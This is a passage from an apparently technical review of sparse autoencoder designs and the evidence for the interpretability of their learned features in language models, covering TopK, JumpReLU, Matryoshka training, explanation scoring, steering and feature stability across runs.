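The most informative test of the 16-million-feature SAE replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstructions. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same SAE looks far better, at 98.2%, on the scale that Bricken and colleagues used, where zeroed activations score 0% and the real ones 100%. But zeroing is an even poorer baseline here than it was for their single MLP, because it erases nearly everything in the residual stream. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 nats, for example, a score of 98.2% would still mean an increase of 0.18 nats. A language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase can cancel the gains from a large part of the training.

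Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with compute for this reason. It also suggests that the features are far from complete. Replacing the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. At the same reconstruction error and sparsity, though, TopK raised the language model's loss less than the other designs they tested.

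### Codes that work at more than one length

In a progressive code, the first part of the message is enough for a rough reconstruction, and each further part improves it. Some image formats work this way, and an SAE's code can too if one sends the strongest features first.

Gao and colleagues tested this by changing k after training. A TopK SAE worked well with fewer active features than it had trained with, and it improved slightly with a few more. The error rose substantially when k was well above its training value. If an SAE trains at k = 32, for instance, the feature with the 100th-largest activation on an input doesn't contribute to that input's reconstruction, so training never corrects its value there. Including that feature at test time adds something close to noise.

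The remedy, Multi-TopK, is to train at two values of k at once with the loss

L(k) + L(4k)/8.

For k = 32, the SAE reconstructs each vector twice, from its 32 strongest features and from its 128 strongest, and the second error counts one eighth as much as the first. This was enough to give a progressive code at every length tested, but the error at k itself was slightly higher than with a plain TopK SAE.

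An engineer storing embeddings can therefore keep one long code per document and drop its weakest entries later to save space. Plain TopK already allows codes shorter than the training k. Multi-TopK makes longer codes usable too, so the same SAE can support both a small index and a more accurate one.

### Letting the number of active features vary

Some tokens carry more information than others, but TopK gives every token exactly k features. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and say it would be better to fix only the average number of features per token. They also found that tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present once the model has processed more text.

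One way to let the number of active features vary is to give each feature a threshold. Google DeepMind did this in the JumpReLU SAE, which it used for Gemma Scope, a public set of more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind (2024) explained that the original design made it hard both to detect which features are present and to estimate their strength. The negative bias that filters out interference in a ReLU SAE also lowers the true values. For example, a bias of −0.5 removes dot products up to 0.5, but it also turns a dot product of 0.8 into 0.3. JumpReLU returns 0 at or below the threshold θ and the unchanged value above it, so with θ = 0.5, 0.8 stays 0.8.

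The SAE learns a separate θ for each feature, and the loss penalises the number of active features directly:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₀,

where ‖c‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in the code. Since gradient descent cannot minimise this count directly, training substitutes an estimated slope for values very close to the threshold, a technique called a straight-through estimator. A further drawback of the first JumpReLU SAEs was that λ, like the L1 coefficient, set the number of active features only indirectly.

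Like TopK, BatchTopK sets the number of active features directly, but it does so for a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) used batches of 4,096 tokens in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. With k = 32, their SAE kept the 131,072 largest values in each batch, an average of 32 active features per token. Some tokens got a single feature and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with few features were the marker that opens each text, whose activation contains little information.

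A feature's activity on one token would then depend on which other tokens are in the batch. This is awkward after training, so Bussmann et al. replace the rule with a fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest value the rule kept. The result is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold shared by all features. He et al. also convert their TopK SAEs to a fixed threshold after training, partly so that a feature never stays off merely because others are stronger.

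On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than both TopK and JumpReLU at 16, 32 and 64 active features, and it degraded the language model's predictions less. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, it also had the lowest reconstruction error, but it had a better language model loss than JumpReLU only at 16 active features. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether its features are easier for people to interpret, so their argument for BatchTopK is that it reconstructs activations better and makes the number of active features easy to choose.

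JumpReLU has since gained a similar way to control the number of active features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalises the squared difference between that number and a target. It also penalises features that are active too often, which can eliminate every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

### Why a lower error does not mean better features

All of these designs aim for less error at a given sparsity, but Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE could fully achieve this goal and still explain nothing. An SAE with k = 1 represents each activation as a single direction multiplied by a strength. If its dictionary is unlimited, some feature lies arbitrarily close to every possible direction, so the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly with the sparsest possible code. But the dictionary is then just a catalogue of whole activations, and two texts about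 related subjects need not share any feature.

No real SAE comes near this limit. A k = 1 dictionary would need on the order of 10²⁰⁰ features to reconstruct random directions in 768 dimensions with an error of 0.3. But a milder form of the problem appears at ordinary dictionary sizes. When one concept implies another, a larger dictionary can use one fewer active feature by merging the two.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of feature absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one that responded to female words, including "she", "her" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a new feature responded to that name instead. The new feature's direction can contain both "female"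 and "Lily", so the SAE needs one active feature instead of two. The sparsity goal therefore encourages absorption, which leaves the general feature with unexplained exceptions. In feature splitting, the general feature disappears altogether and only the specific ones remain.

Their remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the features and requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own. For a set of nested sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < n, the loss is

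‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²,

where each x̂ uses only the features up to the corresponding size, and the last uses all n. They also keep the auxiliary loss against dead features. For Gemma 2 2B they used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The first 2,048 cannot rely on a later feature for "Lily", so a general feature for female words is worth more there if it covers the name as well. Later features are free to add detail.

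Shortening a Matryoshka SAE's code keeps the same early features for every input, unlike a progressive code, which keeps the strongest features for each input. A Matryoshka embedding is a dense vector trained, without an SAE, so that its first m numbers can be used alone.

To measure absorption, Bussmann and colleagues looked for features that respond to words beginning with a particular letter, then checked how often such a feature failed to activate on one of those words while a feature for the specific word did. With 40 active features on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train and explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% against 72%, so choosing by reconstruction error would favor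 the BatchTopK SAE despite its much higher absorption rate.

They also compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. On almost all of their measures, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as they grew, while other designs often got worse. So for the older designs, reconstruction error can fall with size, as in Gao and colleagues' scaling law, while the features become less useful. However, most of Gao and colleagues' own quality measures improved with size, so the effect depends on the measure.

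Two SAEs with the same error and the same sparsity can preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small. In each pair, one SAE had an extra loss term that compared what linear predictors could recover from the reconstructed activations with what they could recover from the originals. The reconstruction errors within a pair differed by less than 0.4%, but the extra term reduced the distortion in these predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%. A similar pair trained on a Pythia model, however, showed no gain when the predictors could use only a few features.

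### Designs in use in 2026

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU determine which features are active, and the Matryoshka loss determines how the dictionary is organised, so many researchers now combine one of the three with the Matryoshka loss. The two largest recent releases differ in their methods. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and follows Gao and colleagues closely. It uses plain TopK with k set to 50 or 100, dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features, and the auxiliary loss with its original weight of 1/32. Almost all of these SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead features. The team also removed activations with extremely large values, which appear most often at the first token of a text.

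Gemma Scope 2, released for the Gemma 3 models, combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training and offers dictionaries of up to about a million features. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps the SAEs find more useful concepts and corrects flaws. Researchers now often study these SAEs themselves. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which examines how stable sets of active features are, uses them for all the figures in its main text.

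Researchers who train their own SAEs most often start from BatchTopK. Deshpande used it for the main experiment on GPT-2 small, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE, with a fixed threshold after training. *VFUSE* (2026) adds the Matryoshka loss to it, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares against BatchTopK with and without that loss. The same methods are also used outside language. *Mind the Tail* (2026) applies SAEs to DINOv3, a vision model, and combines the Matryoshka loss with ReLU, TopK or BatchTopK.

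The L1 penalty is now used mainly as a baseline. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK on three language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and includes plain TopK.

No SAE design has displaced all the others, and some of the people who built them no longer see design as the most important question. McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited" about basic research into new SAE designs than about using SAEs to trace computations in large models and to debug strange behaviour. They also note that researchers still don't agree on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its features.

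## Evidence that the learned features are interpretable

People who call an SAE feature interpretable may mean that it activates on one recognisable kind of input, that a short description predicts where it activates, or that changing it alters the model's output as the description implies. A feature can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about sentiment. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, allow a researcher to steer the model towards a sentiment, or represent the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each needs a different test.

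### What a feature responds to

The most direct way to check whether a feature is interpretable is to list the tokens on which it is active. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a feature that activates mostly on apostrophes. Its strongest activations are nearly all on apostrophes, and the weaker ones include other punctuation. They compared this feature with the coordinate of the residual stream that best represents apostrophes. A large share of that coordinate's highest values occur on apostrophes, but very few of its middle and lower values do.

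Even for this feature, the label "apostrophes" is too broad. The same SAE has another feature for apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "they'll", one for "don't" and "won't", and one for the apostrophe after an O, as in O'Brien. Cunningham and colleagues found the original feature by running a sentence with an apostrophe through the model and checking which features were most active, so the example is hand-picked. They also note that counting tokens works only for features that respond to a small set of tokens.

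More abstract features require someone to judge whether a passage fits. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Another responds to transit infrastructure, including trains, tunnels, ferries and wormholes. Both features also activate on relevant images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

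Templeton and colleagues then gave Claude 3 Opus a scoring rubric and about 1,000 activations of each of four such features. It rated all the text that strongly activated a feature as highly consistent with that feature's proposed meaning. The team chose these four features because their meanings were straightforward, and says they do not represent the whole dictionary.

Weak activations are harder to interpret. When Gao and colleagues looked at activations drawn at random instead of only the strongest, they found that a large fraction, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning that many GPT-4 features still respond to a mixture of things. They thought better methods and larger SAEs might fix this.

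Gao and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a concept and looking for a feature that matches it. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on matters such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they fitted a classifier to every feature separately:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wz + b))),

where z is the feature's value before the TopK step, w and b are fitted numbers, and p is the predicted probability of "yes". The SAE's score on the task is the lowest cross-entropy that any single feature achieves. With equal numbers of yes and no answers, guessing gives 0.69 and a perfect feature gives a value near 0.

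On GPT-2 small, SAE features did substantially better than single coordinates of the residual stream, and TopK generally did better than the L1 design. On GPT-4, the scores improved throughout training even though the SAE wasn't trained on the labels. Part of the advantage over raw coordinates may arise because a large SAE offers many thousands of candidates for each task, while GPT-2 small's residual stream offers only 768. The measure also depends on the researchers' guesses about which concepts a model should represent, so a clear feature that none of the 61 tasks covers doesn't improve an SAE's score.

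### Automated interpretation

Nobody can read through the activations of every feature in a large dictionary, so Cunningham and colleagues used a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had developed for neurons earlier in 2023. One language model writes a description of the feature, and another uses the description to predict where the feature activates. For each feature, they followed these steps:

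1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They recorded the feature's activation on every token and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They picked the 20 fragments with the highest activations, showed GPT-4 five of them with the values for each token, and asked it to explain when the feature activates.
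3. They gave this explanation to GPT-3.5 and had it predict the value on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these had high activations and five came from a random draw.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and the actual values over all 640 tokens.

If a is the actual value on a token, p the predicted value, and ā and p̄ their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² ).

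The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so predictions that are all half the correct size can still score 1.

The first five features of an SAE trained on layer 1 of Pythia-70M's residual stream give an idea of typical results. Their order is arbitrary, so they weren't chosen for being clear.

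| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

Even the best of these correlations accounts for only about a third of the variance in the feature's values. That feature is the most predictable of the five, but its description names several unrelated things, so it does not respond to one recognisable kind of input.

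The scores are more informative when compared with those of directions chosen in other ways. For each layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 SAE features and 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions with the most variance, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values depart most from a bell curve.

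In the early layers, the SAE features scored far higher than all of these baselines. The stream's own coordinates scored no better than random directions, as expected if individual coordinates have no particular meaning. The SAE's lead shrank with depth. ICA had caught up by layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the last layer. In MLP activations, the method still found many features that were more interpretable than the neurons, despite a large number of dead features.

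PCA and ICA directions might be harder to describe than SAE features because each direction has a positive value on about half of all tokens, while an SAE feature is active on few. To check this, Cunningham and colleagues limited PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per token as the SAE, which closed only a small part of the gap in interpretability scores. They also found that dictionaries with half as many features as the residual stream has dimensions scored about as well per feature as larger ones, so a high average score does not mean that the features cover most of what the activations contain.

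The SAE's lead fades in later layers, perhaps because SAEs work less well there, or because later features are easier to describe by the tokens they make the model predict, which were not in GPT-4's input. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It compares features with the model's token tables, without running any text. A feature's encoder vector shows which input tokens tend to switch it on, and its decoder direction shows which output tokens it promotes.

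In Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder vectors in the first layers matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Almost no decoder directions matched a coherent group of output tokens at the start of the model, but over half did in the final layer. A method based only on inputs would miss this coherence in the late features. In the two Gemma 2 models, however, coherent groups were most common at both ends of the network.

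### How a poor description can score well

Gao and colleagues cite a unit, found by Bills and colleagues, that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that predicts activity on every "stop" is too broad but still gets a high score.

The test fragments come mostly from places where the unit is active. Suppose the description predicts activation on every "stop", but the unit activates only on the one in ten that follow "don't" or "can't". The description then has perfect recall but only 10% precision. If the unit is equally strong wherever it activates, the correlation over ordinary text is about √(precision × recall), or 0.32. But if each of the ten test fragments contains "don't stop" once and no other "stop", the correlation is 1.

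Cunningham and colleagues' random fragments don't solve this problem, because the researchers used only fragments in which the feature's value varied. A passage that contains "stop the car" but never activates the feature would therefore be excluded from the test. When they scored features on random fragments alone, all the methods scored considerably lower, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives. Gao and colleagues add that overly broad descriptions become a more serious problem in larger SAEs, whose features are sparser and more specific.

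Measuring precision properly means making predictions on large amounts of text where the feature is inactive, which takes a lot of compute with a model like GPT-4. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the English description with a set of token patterns, using an improved version of Neuron to Graph. This method takes a text that activates the feature and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces each remaining token with a blank to test whether it matters, and turns those that don't into wildcards. For the unit above, this would give patterns such as "don't stop" but not "stop" alone. Gao and colleagues built the patterns from up to 16 random activations of each feature and measured recall on another 16.

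One of their example features had token patterns with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had patterns with 0.06 and 0.05. The second feature may still be meaningful, because token patterns can express only very simple rules. A feature for sarcasm, for example, would score poorly however clear it was. The patterns generally captured features best in SAEs with large dictionaries and few active features. At the same dictionary size and similar sparsity, patterns for TopK features had over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU features, with slightly lower precision.

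Mixing fragments that have high activations with random ones also means that a description can earn much of the available score by identifying the right kind of document, even if it doesn't indicate which tokens in it matter. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured this problem on 400 neurons from OpenAI's original data. GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A rule that ignores both the description and the text, and predicts 1 for every token in the five fragments with the highest activations and 0 everywhere else, scored 0.227. GPT-4 was not given the information about which fragments those were, so the comparison is not evidence that it cheated.

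Newer tests have a similar weakness. In one called fuzzing, a language model is given a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the feature's description. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs of this test from Neuronpedia, a public website that displays SAE features. Texts in which the feature was inactive usually had more marks than texts in which it was active. A rule given the number of marks in the inactive texts reached 96.9% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of text, without using any description, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

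However, the language models may not have been using the marks in this way. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same distribution of marks, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, but that of one of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, barely changed. Chen finds that one can conclude little from the level of a score alone, but does not find that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong.

A better control is to shuffle the descriptions among the features. Chen did this for 49 features of a GPT-2 small SAE, with text cut at random positions. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Most of the 0.331 came from picking out the right tokens within a text. Descriptions of SAE features therefore contain information about when the features activate, but far from enough to predict the activations exactly.

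### Changing features and watching the output

None of these tests shows whether the language model uses a feature. To find out, researchers change the feature's value and let the rest of the model run. Cunningham and colleagues did this with activation patching on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". They also ran the model on the same text with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied feature values from that run into the first to see how few were needed to make the model's predictions match those for the Vanessa text.

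At each token position i, they replaced the residual-stream vector xᵢ with

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σ (c̄ᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ) fⱼ, summed over the features j in a chosen set F.

Here cᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in the Bob sentence, c̄ᵢⱼ is its value in the Vanessa sentence, and fⱼ is its direction. If a feature has the value 0.2 in the first and 0.9 in the second, the patch adds 0.7 times its direction. The rest of xᵢ, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, stays unchanged. The measure of success was the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and those for the Vanessa sentence, which is 0 when the two match exactly. An existing search algorithm ranked the features by how much patching them reduced this divergence on 50 examples.

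In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, patching SAE features reached a given divergence from the target predictions with fewer patches and smaller changes to the vectors than patching PCA directions. An SAE trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit depends on sparsity. But sparser dictionaries were also less accurate, so even patching many of their features left the predictions further from the target.

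The experiment shows that a few SAE features carry much of the information about who receives the snack. It does not test whether anyone's description of those features is accurate, because a small set of features that no human could describe would have produced the same result.

The apostrophe feature shows a more direct link between a feature's description and its effect on the model's output. When Cunningham and colleagues lowered the activation along its direction until the feature switched off, the score of the token "s" fell more than that of any other token, as one would expect from a feature that responds to apostrophes in words like "let's". In total, though, the scores of about 12,000 tokens fell at least slightly.

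They also traced how Pythia-70M computes one feature in its last layer. This feature responds to text inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all versions of a closing parenthesis. They collected 20 contexts in which its activation was at least half its maximum. They then removed each feature of the previous layer separately and ranked them by how much their removal weakened the parenthesis feature. They repeated this for the highest-ranked features, building a tree of causes that goes back through the layers. They expected the earlier features to detect things that come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates, acronyms and phrases.

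### How many tokens one feature affects

Gao and colleagues measured effects across whole SAEs, on the hypothesis that a natural feature should influence only a few outputs. They removed one feature at a time from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and recorded the change in the score of every vocabulary token at 16 positions. They subtracted the median change at each position, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. They then joined all the changes into one long list v and calculated

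(‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂)²,

the squared ratio of the sum of absolute values to the ordinary length. If m entries change by the same amount and the rest stay at zero, this equals exactly m. It can therefore serve as an effective count of the tokens affected.

The count was 10% to 14% of the maximum for SAE features and 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream, close to the 64% expected for random changes. SAE features therefore have much more concentrated effects than raw coordinates, but their effects are still broad. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so 10% to 14% is equivalent to changing 5,000 to 7,000 of them equally at every position.

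Concentrated effects also trade off against simple descriptions. Allowing more active features per token made the effects more concentrated and improved the results on the 61 classification tasks, but made the features harder to capture with token patterns. At 512 active features, close to the 768 dimensions of the activations, the effects became less concentrated and the classification results got worse too.

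### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Removing a feature can understate its importance, because other features may carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant character in language models, found in a preliminary check that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it. Steering avoids this problem by increasing a feature's activation instead.

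Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by changing a feature's value inside the SAE and putting the decoded vector back into the residual stream. They report that features respond to abstract behaviours and also cause them. In the best-known case, called Golden Gate Claude, strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model mention the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects and even describe itself as the bridge. The feature's description was based on the text that activates it, and in this case it also predicted the effect of strengthening the feature.

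However, the demonstration used a feature with an unusually clear meaning. Strong steering also pushes the residual stream to values it rarely or never reaches on ordinary text. A large effect therefore shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses the feature that way. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception, and they similarly caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

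### Descriptions and effects at scale

More recent studies have tested many more features. Liu and Deng looked for features whose decoder direction promotes a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". By their criteria, these make up about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. The share depends on their thresholds, but a separate language model's classifications mostly matched theirs.

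They then removed 100 such features from each of 16 model and layer combinations in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the change in the score of each feature's top token. As a control, they removed a feature of similar strength that was active at the same position but had no coherent group of tokens. The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. So the effects of about a quarter of Gemma 2's features can be described simply, and the description usually predicts which token will change.

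A description of what activates a feature is a less reliable guide to its effect on the model's output. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to describe activation and effect separately for 250 features across five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The agent could run experiments and revise its descriptions up to ten times. An input description passed only if at least 80% of the prompts it covered activated the feature and at least 80% of similar prompts outside its scope did not. This requirement penalises descriptions that are too broad, like "stop" in the earlier example. An output description had to match the tokens that became more likely when the researchers intervened on the feature.

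Both descriptions passed for 215 of the 250 features (86%). This is an optimistic estimate of how often a good description exists, because the agent could keep revising its answers against these tests. The input and output descriptions had the same core meaning for only 29.3% of the 215 features. One of these features responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone". These are the only features for which one label describes both input and output. For another 63.7%, the meanings differed but were recognisably connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Liu and colleagues found no connection for the remaining 7%, which include a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

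These categories rely partly on judgements by language models, but other researchers have found similar mismatches. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features that activate when a model makes disclaimers about being an AI. Steering with these features made a Qwen model write in a contemplative voice and a Gemma model write as a collective "we". In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that features steer Gemma 2 models well when their top tokens match their effect on the generated text. Features whose top tokens match only the text that activates them were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the intended concept.

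A feature's effect can also change from one context to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of features that help Gemma-2-2B represent which country a city is in. They removed each feature in at least eight contexts and compared how the scores of all output tokens changed. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the residual stream, but later layers can turn this into a different change in the output each time. Removing a feature for France might make other countries more likely in one prompt and affect the choice of language in another.

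Very few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. There were 5 out of 7,715 in an SAE with ReLU, 14 out of 1,167 with TopK and 6 out of 1,750 with Matryoshka BatchTopK. The criteria were strict, and a further 14% to 36% of features had effects that varied along a small number of directions. All the results come from a single layer of one model.

A feature can be important even if its direction is inconsistent. Hoang and colleagues also looked for features that were active on nearly every prompt of a task. In one task, the model has to learn from examples which label goes with which words. Removing nine such TopK features cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The features the model needs for this task have to push it towards a different word in each prompt, so no fixed list of promoted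 tokens could describe what they do.

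## Whether the features belong to the model, and whether they are useful

The tests so far examined one SAE at a time. A feature could pass all of them and still depend on the SAE's random initialization, or reflect a pattern in the text that the language model did nothing to create. These possibilities would matter little to someone who only wants a readable summary of some activations, but they are serious problems for anyone who hopes to list everything a model represents and check the list for dangerous concepts.

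### Whether a second training run finds the same features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on activations from the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Features have no fixed order, so the twelfth feature of one SAE may correspond to the thirty-thousandth of another. To match features between two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the features met this standard,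 and only 30% did for SAEs with 131,072 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B.

Comparing more training runs only slowly increases the share of features found in more than one. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while using larger dictionaries or more active features at once reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did, and Delisle and Tan later found the same for the most important features.

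The features without a counterpart in the other SAE had less accurate descriptions on average, but some were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of whether it picks out the texts that activate the feature. The feature paired with it in the other SAE activated on something unrelated, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. Any single SAE therefore misses some features that people would find meaningful.

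*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this instability is less damaging than it first appears. The paper estimates how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in an independent run. Stable features were mainly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the language model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare surface forms.

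Their experiments on artificial data suggest one reason for the disagreement between runs. If a concept occupies a plane instead of a line, runs can agree on the plane but divide it differently. Suppose one SAE covers the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another uses the same three rotated by 60 degrees. Both sets can rebuild any vector in the plane. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would count none as shared.

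### What a larger dictionary adds

The features an SAE finds also depend on its dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any size yields a "canonical" set, one that is unique and complete and whose features cannot be broken down further.

One test of completeness was to add features one by one from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768, both trained on GPT-2 small. Adding a feature improves the reconstruction if it captures something new, but worsens it if it duplicates existing features, because the SAE then adds the same information twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, and 657 of the 1,536 had no close counterpart. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the smaller SAE's squared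 error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the rise in the larger SAE. So the smaller SAE misses some information entirely and describes other information more coarsely.

To test whether features break down further, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of the meta-SAE features that made up an original feature, it picked the right original out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

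Sparsity encourages such compounds. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active at a time. This makes the code sparser but adds no information. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the pieces don't account for a large part of the average feature. The "Einstein" feature may therefore be a compound that also contains something specific to Einstein.

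### The atomic theory and its recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a true set of features could exist even though SAEs of different sizes disagree. They assume that every vector f(x) is a sum of fixed directions a₁ to a_M, the "atoms":

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

with at most K of the strengths zᵢ(x) above zero for any text x. The total M is unknown and probably much larger than any SAE's dictionary, so the practical question is what an SAE learns when it has room for only some of the atoms.

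Their answer is the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, number the atoms from the most to the least common, and let

T(m) = p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + p₍ₘ₊₂₎ + … + p_M

be the total frequency of all atoms after the m-th. Under certain conditions, an SAE with m features recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. A larger dictionary makes T(m) smaller, so more atoms pass the test, and those that passed before still do. SAEs of different sizes should therefore share a core of common features.

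Merging two atoms into one feature helps a small SAE save room only if the atoms nearly always occur together. If the SAE learns a single direction for "dog in a park", for example, it needs a second direction to cancel the park when the dog is indoors, whereas a feature for "dog" would have been enough. The theorem assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, which excludes the case where merging helps. A second theorem extends the result to concepts that imply one another.

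Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as 1/i², T(m) shrinks roughly as 1/m and the number of guaranteed atoms grows as √m, so making the dictionary 32 times larger guarantees fewer than six times as many atoms. In their simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

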